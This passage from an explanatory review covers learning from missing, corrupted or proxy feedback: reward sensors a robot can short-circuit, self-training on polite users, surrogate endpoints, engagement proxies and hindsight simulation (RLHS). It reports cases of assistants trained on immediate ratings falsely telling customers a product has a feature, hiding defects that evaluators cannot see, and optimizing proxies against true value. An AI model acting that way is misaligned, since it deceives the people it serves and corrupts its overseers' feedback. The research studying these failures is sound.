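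The method beat Parisi and colleagues' in 43 of 48 test problems and matched it in the other five. In another test, some cells of a grid had rewards that the system could never see, and the new method learned to avoid them while the older one kept visiting them. That result partly reflects the test's design, because the hidden rewards were all −10, the worst value possible, so assuming the worst happened to be correct. The method would have avoided those cells even if their rewards had been high. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the older method would eventually reach the same result if it started with pessimistic estimates instead of random ones.

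### From the watched half of the room to the other half

These methods treat each state separately, so the robot can't apply what it learns about a fern in the kitchen to a fern in the hall. A neural network can generalize from one to the other. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this in a room where the robot saw its rewards only in the left half. The problem is formally unsolvable, because the same observations would fit a world in which nobody should water the plants on the right. But the network predicted that plants on the right were like plants on the left, and the robot earned nearly as much reward in the right half as in the left.

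They then put cacti in the unmonitored half. The robot lost 1 point for watering a cactus but never saw this happen. It watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, although its input clearly distinguished them. They call this *overgeneralization*. As before, the robot inferred that things on the right are like things on the left, and it could not have learned from its observations that this inference was sound for ferns but not for cacti.

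In the last experiment, the monitored half had ordinary plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also had kinds of plants that the robot had never seen. The input described each kind by three numbers, such as (1, 1, 0) for an ordinary plant and (0, 1, 1) for a cactus. The robot watered one new kind, coded (1, 0, 0), about 4.0 times per episode on average, though this average varied a great deal between runs. It watered the ordinary plants in the monitored half less often, 3.3 times per episode. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network treated the new kind as a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's. The robot never watered two other new kinds.

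To make the robot more careful, the experiment used 500 reward models trained from different random starting points. Their predictions are similar where they have data and tend to differ elsewhere. The method repeatedly draws ten models and improves the policy using the one that gives it the lowest score. This cut watering of the (1, 0, 0) plant to about a fifth, while the robot watered ordinary plants slightly more than before. Using the average of the five lowest of the ten scores worked almost as well.

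So the robot can act on familiar plants and hold back on unfamiliar ones without anyone listing the unfamiliar ones in advance. Holding back can still be wrong, because a new kind of plant that needs water will die if the robot doesn't water it.

### When the reward is shown but wrong

All of this work assumes that the monitor is truthful, so the system can at least tell when a reward is missing. A wrong reward is harder to detect because it looks like any other number. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies wrong rewards. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The paper models this with a *corruption function*, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward the system observes.

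If there are no limits on how observed rewards can be corrupted, no learning method does well in every case. Suppose a robot's sensor shows a reward of 1 for showering and 0.6 for baking cakes. In one possible world, baking is really worth 0.6 and showering is worth 0. In another, showering is worth 1 and baking is worth only 0.4. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it can't tell which one it is in. If it always showers, it loses 0.6 per step in the first world, and if it always bakes, it loses 0.6 per step in the second. It minimizes its worst-case loss by choosing each with equal probability, which loses an average of 0.3 per step in either world. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, any policy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer.

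Assuming that corruption is rare doesn't help much. Suppose a system treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, is told that at most two states are corrupt, and can get good rewards in many places. It can still end up in a state with nearly the lowest true reward, because it has no way to find out which states are corrupt. With ten states that might be corrupt, its worst-case loss approaches 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step. This case was constructed for a proof, but it shows that treating the observed reward only as evidence isn't enough to prevent large losses.

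The decoupled feedback mentioned earlier does help. If the robot receives reports about the shower's reward in the kitchen and the hall as well as in the shower itself, the two correct reports outnumber the wrong one, and the robot can go by the majority. Everitt and colleagues prove that the system can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of states that could be corrupt. Careful human evaluation, as used in semi-supervised reinforcement learning, can provide such reports.

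The proof assumes that errors depend on where the system is when it receives the report, which is reasonable for a faulty sensor. The proof doesn't cover a person who is mistaken about the shower and gives the same wrong answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues say that evaluators' misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

### Users who thank the system for failing

A system that learns from its users after release faces both problems, because many users say nothing and some who do respond are mistaken or merely polite. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small language models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) that worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study covers 127 runs with only simulated users, the longest lasting a year.

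Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the user knew whether the purchase was right. The table gives average scores out of 100 after two weeks. Starting scores were about 13 to 15. The two rows for separate models come from later experiments, in which the simulated users reacted less clearly.

| Who chose the lessons | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's record of the true outcome | 63.2 |
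| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| A separate model that scored the user's reaction | 22.5 |
| A separate model that first checked for a clear verdict | 45.1 |
| Nobody, so the model did not train | 14.2 |

Models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then got worse. In the year-long runs, where the model also received feedback from the user, the average score peaked at 52 and ended at 5.

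The separate model in the fourth row was given only the user's request and reaction, and the working model could not change it. This judge could mistake politeness for success. When one user who had bought nothing thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, it gave the top score. In three of its five runs, the working model learned from such reactions on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3, and never recovered. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs reached 53 to 60 on day 14, but by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. They had been learning from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

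A few false lessons were enough to ruin a run. Of the 20 runs that used a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. The models mostly learned a simple behavior, completing a purchase, and the models that collapsed had stopped buying.

In the customer-service tests, the customer couldn't see the database that showed whether the assistant had done the task. The improved judge correctly interpreted the customers' thanks as sincere, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The larger model's score on all test tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. The customers' inability to see the database can't explain the whole fall, because the same model dropped to 13% when it learned only from true successes. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could also be chance. The difference was clearer on airline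 tasks, where the model scored 2% after learning from customers and 35% after learning from true outcomes.

Kongsilp concludes that a user's verdict is worth learning from only where the user could check the result. Conversations recorded before any training show how much the value of approval as evidence can vary between tasks. The judge detected user approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures in retail, but after 6% of successes and 30% of failures for airlines. If one task in four succeeds, approval means a 74% chance of success in retail but only a 6% chance for airlines, where it was evidence of failure. These figures rest on only 34 approvals, so the exact percentages mean little, but a developer who had pooled the two kinds of task would have missed the difference.

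Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do as well as from what they say. Someone who politely gives up doesn't buy anything, and a mistake the customer couldn't see may show up later as a returned item or a cancelled booking. The study didn't test this, and the evidence would arrive with a delay.

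## Can early signs stand in for an outcome that is measured late or never?

Returned items, cancelled bookings and exam results can come weeks or months after the work they would help to judge. Developers who can't wait that long need a *surrogate*, an early, measurable outcome that stands in for a later or hidden one. Doctors and economists have used surrogates for decades. Some have predicted the later outcome closely, but relying on others has led to deaths.

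### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into a single prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. An experiment records who received a treatment and what happened soon afterwards, but not the late outcome. Past data record the early and late outcomes of other people, but not who received the treatment. The method has three steps:

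1. In the past data, learn to predict the late outcome from the early outcomes and people's background characteristics.
2. Apply that prediction, the *surrogate index*, to everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the untreated group's average prediction from the treated group's.

With Y for the late outcome, S for the early outcomes and X for the background characteristics, the index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

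which is the average late outcome among people in the past data with early outcomes s and background x.

Suppose among past pupils, each extra homework mark went with 0.5 more exam marks, and each extra weekly hour of practice went with 4 more. In a trial, a tutoring program raises homework by 6 marks and practice by half an hour a week. The estimated effect on the exam is 0.5 × 6 + 4 × 0.5 = 5 marks, and the parent can have that estimate by autumn.

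The estimate is correct on average if three assumptions hold. In the table, W indicates whether a pupil got the program, D indicates which of the two datasets the pupil is in, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". S(1) and Y(1) are the outcomes a pupil would have with the program, and S(0) and Y(0) are the outcomes without it.

| Assumption | In symbols | What it means for the tutoring trial |
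|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1), given X, in the experiment | Among pupils with the same background, those who got the program were not already likely to do better or worse. Random assignment guarantees this. |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y, given S and X, in the experiment | Among pupils with the same background, homework and practice, having had the program makes no difference to the exam. |
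| Comparability | D ⊥ Y, given S and X | Pupils with the same background, homework and practice do equally well in the exam, whichever dataset they are in. |

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways surrogacy can fail. First, the program may affect the exam in a way the early outcomes don't show, perhaps by teaching pupils to stay calm. Recording more early outcomes helps with this. Second, the early outcomes and the exam may share a hidden cause. If ambitious pupils do more homework and also do better in exams for other reasons, the past data overstate how much a better homework mark adds to the exam result, and the estimate is too high. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for data with hidden causes of this kind.

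Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't tell from the two datasets whether the assumptions hold. Testing them requires an experiment that measures the late outcome.

### Nine years of job training in six quarters

They did this with GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. In a randomized trial in Riverside in the late 1980s, 4,405 people were offered the programme and 1,040 were not, and researchers later obtained nine years of employment records. Over those 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.2.

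Athey and colleagues set Riverside's late outcomes aside and tried to recover this figure from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments. Their past data covered 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. They compared the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters observed | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
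|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| Actual effect over 36 quarters | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, and the effect was large at first but faded. The naive estimate misses the fading. After six quarters, the index differed from the full trial's estimate by only 0.3 points, and it was available seven and a half years earlier. The comparison slightly favours the index, because the 36-quarter average includes the six quarters already observed. The index's standard error was 0.6, half that of the full trial, though the paper's abstract puts the reduction at 35%. The index can be more precise than the real outcome because it leaves out later fluctuations unrelated to the programme.

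Athey and colleagues also used the full records to test the assumptions. After accounting for six quarters of early outcomes, they found no clear sign that the programme affected employment in any other way. But the comparability assumption failed, because Riverside residents' later employment was about 1.1 points lower than that of people elsewhere with the same background and early outcomes, a gap of about three standard errors.

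The index was nearly right even though one of its assumptions was false. That is encouraging, but a good match in one place therefore doesn't establish that the assumptions hold in the next. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data are consistent with any effect between −18.6 and 12.4 points, and without the comparability assumption, the range is −7.6 to 19.4. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. A scheme that kept people in a classroom for a year would need its own entry, since it would lower early employment even if it worked.

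### The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die of heart disease, and some drugs suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether the drugs would prevent deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for two of them, encainide and flecainide. Of 1,498 patients with at least six extra beats an hour, 755 received one of the drugs and 743 a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of 10 months per patient. Patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the placebo group's risk of death (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times its risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm (1.7 to 7.9).

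*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, as doctors had intended, and that a follow-up trial of a third drug ended in 1992 because that drug also raised mortality. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment makes the true outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate generally goes with a better true outcome.

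*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that dangerous heart events were about as common with the drugs as with the placebo, but more often fatal with the drugs. This looks like a failure of surrogacy, because the drugs affected survival in a way that a count of extra beats doesn't capture. No number of records from patients who hadn't taken the drugs could have revealed this effect.

High blood pressure is a much better surrogate than extra heartbeats. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, explains that lowering it brings no immediate benefit, but trials had amply shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes. New blood-pressure drugs therefore only had to lower blood pressure. Unlike with extra heartbeats, researchers had already lowered blood pressure and then counted heart attacks and strokes.

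Even then, a new drug may have effects of its own. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* gives rosiglitazone as a more recent case of harm. Regulators approved this diabetes drug because it lowered blood glucose.

### Why optimizing a surrogate can break it

Doctors chose the heart drugs because the drugs suppressed extra beats. In untreated patients, having few extra beats may have been a sign of a healthier heart, but a drug can remove the beats without making the heart healthier. Any search for actions that improve a surrogate can have the same problem, because it also finds actions that improve the surrogate but not the outcome.

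Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people mostly clicked because they were interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. Clickbait attracts clicks from people who aren't interested, so those clicks are less predictive. Adding time spent on the website as another surrogate helps, because disappointed visitors tend to leave. But a system that optimized both clicks and time on the site could still learn to hold visitors' attention without making them want the product.

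A tutoring program that does the pupils' homework for them would have a similar effect. Suppose it raises homework marks by 20 and cuts practice by an hour a week. The index predicts a gain of 0.5 × 20 − 4 × 1 = 6 exam marks, compared with 5 for the program that doesn't do their homework, although the pupils have probably learned less.

Stronger optimization also magnifies errors that were already there. Suppose surrogacy holds but the past data mispredict the late outcome by up to c for people with given early outcomes. Leaving out background characteristics, Athey and colleagues' limit on the error in the estimated effect is

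c × average of |ρ(S) − ρ| / (ρ(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the share of people who received the treatment, and ρ(S) is the chance that someone with early outcomes S received it. Let ρ be one half and c be 5 exam marks. If the program changes early outcomes so little that this chance is 45% or 55%, the estimate can be off by at most 1 mark. If it changes them so much that the chance is 10% or 90%, the estimate can be off by up to 8 marks. A system that optimizes the surrogate changes it as much as it can. Even if nobody is gaming the surrogate, the option with the highest prediction also tends to be one whose prediction is too high by chance.

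How often this happens in practice depends on what people change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts also found it hard to do better than measuring the outcome of interest early. They mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision, which explains the apparent conflict with the GAIN results. The naive GAIN estimate always had the right sign, so it would have misled only someone who needed to know how large the effect was, for instance to weigh it against the cost.

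Reversals were more common when platforms changed how they judged the quality of content. For a random group of users, Facebook weakened its quality measures, including clickbait detection. A month later these users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active than other users. When Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher after a year. In both cases, a recommender trained on the first month's results would have favored the option that led to less use in the long run.

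One participant described how a platform might deliberately break a surrogate. Suppose users who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60. A team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 activity without producing whatever had linked it to day-60 activity.

Optimizing a surrogate can also work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which customers to target, then measured their actual revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, the researchers could not distinguish the index's estimates of the treatment's effect from the real ones. A policy that directly maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. The policy based on the index performed similarly to one learned from the true outcome, but Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little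 statistical power.

The workshop's participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, because data on ordinary users make it hard to separate cause and effect from traits such as free time. But few platforms have enough long experiments, and they tend to end experiments early when the effects are very large. Past experiments therefore provide the least evidence about the big changes that an optimizer would look for. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. Where one is impractical, developers can try simulating the later outcome.

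### Inferring value from a signal people trust

A surrogate index needs past cases in which someone measured the late outcome, and nobody has such a record of whether users valued a post. Clicks and replies are weak evidence, since people also click out of curiosity and reply in anger. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as a latent variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. They infer V from all of a user's behaviours with the help of an *anchor*, a behaviour A whose relation to value the designer is willing to assume.

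They applied this to three days of notifications that Twitter's algorithms had sent to millions of users. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody clicks it on a notification they value. They also assumed beforehand that users value half of all notifications, which mainly affects the scale of the estimates.

Suppose users click the button on 1% of all notifications. If half are worthless and only worthless ones get the click, users must click it on 2% of the worthless ones. Now suppose they click it on only 0.2% of the notifications they replied to. If a reply doesn't change how readily people use the button on something worthless, then

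P(V = 0 | reply) = P(A = 1 | reply) / P(A = 1 | V = 0) = 0.002 / 0.02 = 0.1

so a reply means a 90% chance that the user valued the notification. Nobody had to decide how much a reply should count.

For this reasoning to hold, the anchor must meet three conditions. It must carry information about value whatever else the user has done. No other behaviour can depend on it, which is plausible for a button that people press last. Finally, a press must mean the same thing whatever the user did before it.

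The designer must also specify which behaviours influence each other. People are more likely to press "See less often" after opening a notification, probably because they need to see the content to judge it. Suppose they press it on 1.5% of the notifications they clicked on. By the formula above, 75% of those would be worthless, and a click would be evidence that the user did not value the notification. But if people press the button on 4% of the worthless notifications they clicked on, only 0.015 / 0.04 = 37.5% of the clicked notifications would be worthless. The table shows how much this mattered on Twitter. Each figure is the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given one behaviour.

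| Behaviour | All behaviours independent, given value | Some links between behaviours, but none from opening to "See less often" | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it in the app | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watched a video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Followed a link | 0 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |

Most of the zeros in the first column were negative probabilities, which are impossible, so Milli and colleagues rounded them up. The full model also captured differences that would be hard to write down by hand. When a user spent a long time in the app, the estimated chance of value was 91% if the user had entered it through the notification, but only 64% if the user was already there.

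The anchor replaces a long list of arbitrary weights with one assumption that people can examine, though that assumption can still be wrong. Milli and colleagues rejected the "favorite" button as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. "See less often" has similar problems, since someone might value news about a war and still want less of it.

The more serious problem is content that people regret but don't complain about, because the anchor can't correct for a temptation that also keeps people from pressing the button. Suppose users press it on only 0.4% of the worthless items that grip them, instead of the usual 2%. If they press it on 0.3% of all gripping items, three-quarters of those items are worthless. The model, using the 2% rate, would estimate the share at 15% and recommend more gripping items.

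Some of the model's other inputs were rough guesses. To estimate how often people open worthless notifications, Milli and colleagues compared notifications sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones. They call this method heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks will get more clicks for reasons other than value.

The researchers checked only whether the results had the expected pattern, such as a reply counting for more than a click. This is fairly weak evidence, because they had revised the model after an earlier version gave implausible results. They also recommend comparing the estimates with surveys of what users value, and watching whether more people complain or leave once the system starts optimizing for the estimates.

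### A recommender trained on what users do next

A system at Pinterest, a site where users collect images called Pins, uses later behaviour without an anchor. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's attempt to make recommendations that would bring people back. Return visits are rare, come late and are hard to attribute to any one Pin, so the team looked for earlier behaviour that predicted those visits.

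The researchers studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. A model used one day's activity to predict which users would do this, with moderate success. Given one user who became active and one who did not, it ranked the first as more likely to become active 65–70% of the time. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth were good signs. Glancing at many kinds of content was a bad sign after the researchers accounted for how much each user had seen, though it had looked like a good one before that adjustment.

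They turned these findings into *downstream rewards*. One credits a Pin with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, discounting later ones by a factor of γ per step, as in a return. If γ is 0.9 and each save is worth 1, a Pin followed by a save at the first step and another at the fourth gets a reward of 1 + 0.9³ ≈ 1.73. A second reward penalizes Pins that users open and abandon almost immediately. The third favours Pins that engage users outside their usual interests. In most cases, the ranking model learns to predict these rewards alongside immediate actions, and each Pin's score is a weighted sum of the predictions. On the home page, engineers instead implemented the third reward by giving the Pins it favours extra weight in training.

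Wang and colleagues tested each reward on the home page with 1.5% of traffic, usually for three to four weeks. A session counted as "successful" if it included at least one action such as a save, search or download.

| Downstream reward | Successful sessions | Time spent | Also reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.36% | +0.10% | Weekly active users +0.1% |
| Penalty for abandoned Pins | +0.16% | +0.35% | Unsuccessful sessions −0.40% |
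| New interests | +0.1% | +0.15% | Saves on the home page +0.42% |

Pinterest has since also deployed the approach in search, related Pins and notifications. The percentage gains are small, as one would expect from changes to a mature system. The gains in successful sessions also partly follow from how success is defined, since the saves and downloads that earn the reward also make a session count as successful. The rise in weekly active users is better evidence, because the reward did not directly include it.

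The penalty for abandoned Pins failed on its first launch. It applied when a user left a Pin within a second. The overall figures for the home page improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. The same early sign had meant different things in different groups, which the average did not show. A cut-off of half a second for less active users fixed the problem.

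Even the successful tests were short for a claim about long-term effects. Sigerson and colleagues report that a change in ranking on social media can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they rely on correlations to argue that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, and that longer sessions lead users to return sooner. The experiments are more direct evidence for the rewards than this argument is.

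The paper often describes its aim as "long-term user value", but its formal objective is whether a user comes back and stays active or takes any action. None of its outcome measures comes from asking users what they valued. Reports and requests to hide a Pin fell with the revised penalty, which suggests fewer annoying recommendations. Otherwise, the results show only that the system can increase later engagement, which would rise whether a user comes back because she found ideas for her kitchen or opens the app every evening and wishes she didn't.

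## Does showing evaluators simulated consequences give better judgements?

A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation has to guess how well her purchase will turn out, and most of what she knows about it comes from the assistant. Developers can get a better-informed rating by asking her again after the product arrives. If they can't wait, they can have a model predict what will happen and show an evaluator the prediction before asking for a rating. Both approaches use *hindsight feedback*, a judgement given after the evaluator has seen the real or simulated consequences.

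*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the simulated version reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. In the blank-log example, the assistant hid something that had already happened. Here the customer may see the whole conversation, but she doesn't know what will happen afterwards.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define two values that a conversation can have:

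foresight value = Σ b(s) · U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) · U(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world when the conversation ends, and z is the customer's state of mind at that point. U(s, z) is the utility she can expect from then on if the world is in state s and she acts as someone in state of mind z would. b(s) is the probability she gives to state s, and w(s) is the probability given by a *world model*, a system that predicts what will happen. The assistant's words can change b, but they can't change w if developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

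In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution is not specified. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and she chose it.

Suppose buying B is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant's claim raises her confidence from 50% to 95%, the foresight value of buying B rises from 0 to 0.9. A world model that isn't given the conversation and assigns 8K a 20% probability values the purchase at −0.6 whatever the assistant says.

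The assistant can still change the hindsight value by changing what she buys. The hindsight value is −0.6 if the assistant talks her into B and 1 if it tells her the truth and she buys C, so training on hindsight value favours telling the truth in this case.

Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback improves as the evaluator sees further ahead. If she sees N steps of what follows, the error in her comparison of two courses of events is at most

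γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. But the proof assumes that the steps she sees really follow, so it doesn't apply to feedback on a wrong simulation.

### From advice to update

One round of training in the shopping experiment works as follows:

1. The assistant, which can see a table of product features, answers the customer's questions.
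2. The customer, who can't see the table, buys one of three products or nothing.
3. The world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature she needed.
4. An evaluator compares the service in two such cases, knowing how each one turned out, and picks the better.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to give the preferred kind of advice.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step. No people took part in the training. The language model Llama-3.1-70B stood in for the human customer and evaluator and also served as the world model. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models from 2023 and 2024.

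The researchers used three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and every option had a price and eight features. For each setting they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested the assistants on 1,200 further cases. They scored each decision by a simple rule:

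- Choosing nothing is worth 0.
- Choosing an option that doesn't meet the requirement is worth −1.
- Choosing an option that does is worth the lowest price of any qualifying option divided by the price paid.

The customer who needs 8K therefore gets 1 for buying C and 1,438 / 1,860 ≈ 0.77 for buying A.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. The researchers converted satisfaction ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

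| Training method | Feedback | Average satisfaction | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a reward model | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, since only those purchases score below zero. Nearly all the customers were still delighted with the service. Using simulated outcomes lowered satisfaction and raised utility to 0.18, which is not much better than the 0 an assistant would earn by persuading everyone to buy nothing. For restaurants and courses too, Llama-3-8B's immediate ratings rose during ordinary RLHF while utility fell, and hindsight training raised utility.

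### Do real people prefer the result?

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with Llama-3-8B assistants trained in the two ways. Each person received a requirement, asked about products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone rated the service again.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
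|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome. The differences in their later ratings and in utility were far too large to be due to chance. This is the paper's best evidence because real people made the decisions and the ratings. However, they were pretending to shop, with requirements they hadn't chosen, and most finished in about five minutes. The outcomes they saw came from the product table, so the study tested the trained assistants, not the accuracy of a simulator.

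The benefits extended somewhat beyond shopping. The researchers tested the shopping assistants on standard benchmarks without further training. On the part of TrustLLM that measures whether models make things up, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.50 after hindsight training. On HaluEval's question-answering test, which asks a model to spot invented answers, the figures were 0.57, 0.50 and 0.58, so hindsight training's advantage over ordinary RLHF there came mostly from avoiding the damage done by immediate feedback. The hindsight-trained model also refused 71% of requests for private information, compared with 62% for the original and 58% after ordinary RLHF.

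How well the simulated evaluator represents people is less certain. In a separate check on ten scenarios, 30 people each used two shops' assistants and chose the shop they preferred. The language model agreed with the majority in all ten, and its shopping decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But with so few scenarios, a perfect score would still occur about one time in twenty even if the true rate of agreement were only 74%. Comparing the model with the majority also hides disagreement among people, since a 16–14 split counts the same as a unanimous vote.

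Other work has found people harder to simulate accurately. *TellOnce* (2026) tested a simulated user on 790 moments from five AI researchers' work with coding agents. In the moments when a researcher had corrected the agent, the simulated user identified the preference behind the correction about two-thirds of the time. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) asked language models to play students with a particular misconception. When given feedback, the models tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem again, even if the feedback addressed a different mistake. A simulated customer who gives up false beliefs too easily would make a misleading assistant look less harmful than it is.

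### Are errors in the world model harmless?

Liang and colleagues argue that a world model's mistakes don't give the assistant a reason to mislead anyone, because they don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer. They report that even a weak world model helped. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, training with a reward model gave an average utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the much larger model and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

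The assistant gains by steering the customer towards purchases that the world model's forecasts make look better than they are, even though nothing it says can make the forecast for a given purchase more favourable. Suppose she is choosing between two dishwashers, and the world model forecasts only one month ahead. If the cheaper one breaks down after a year, the forecast will not include the breakdown.

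| What the assistant does | What she buys | Simulated value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the breakdowns | The reliable dishwasher | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Keeps quiet about them | The cheap dishwasher | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Training on the simulated value rewards the assistant for keeping quiet. The forecast for each dishwasher is independent of the assistant's words, as Liang and colleagues require, but the error in one forecast restores an incentive to mislead. This incentive is narrower than the one from immediate feedback, which can reward any pleasing falsehood the customer believes. The simulated value rewards only falsehoods that lead her to choose something the world model overrates.

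An assistant can still deceive evaluators when a simulation is accurate but shows too little. In the human study, buyers learned only whether the product met their requirement. Someone who paid $1,860 for a television would not have learned that $1,438 would have been enough. People who bought nothing received no new information, so an assistant that wrongly told them no product was suitable would have kept its rating. Liang and colleagues call this *partial hindsight*. Their *oracle hindsight*, which reveals everything, brought satisfaction and utility closer together.

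Accurate outcomes can help an evaluator a great deal. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) found that an AI evaluator, Jev, chose options by superficial cues when it had to predict their outcomes and judge them in a single step. When a program supplied the outcomes, Jev solved 87% of household text games, up from 31%. The program could predict outcomes reliably because the games have fixed rules, but a language model has no such rules to rely on when it predicts what will happen to a customer over the next year.

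### A harm that no simulation includes

A simulator's errors can also affect a whole kind of consequence. If no simulated future includes a certain harm, the evaluator's ratings contain no information about it, just as when an evaluator doesn't imagine that tidying a disk could delete backups. Training then doesn't penalize the harm, so the assistant learns to cause it where doing so saves time or money.

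Slow harms are especially easy to leave out of a simulation. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise. If developers trained such a tool by simulating the outcome of each treatment plan, no single outcome would show the specialists losing their skill. A tool that did all the thinking for them could therefore be rated best in every comparison.

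More simulation of the same kind wouldn't help. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compare ways to study long-term use of AI and warn that simulated users can't reveal new risks that are absent from the models' training data. The simulations also become less realistic the longer they run. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight feedback to improve as world models become more capable. That is likely for consequences people already know to look for, but less certain for harms nobody has described yet.

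### Replaying the same morning

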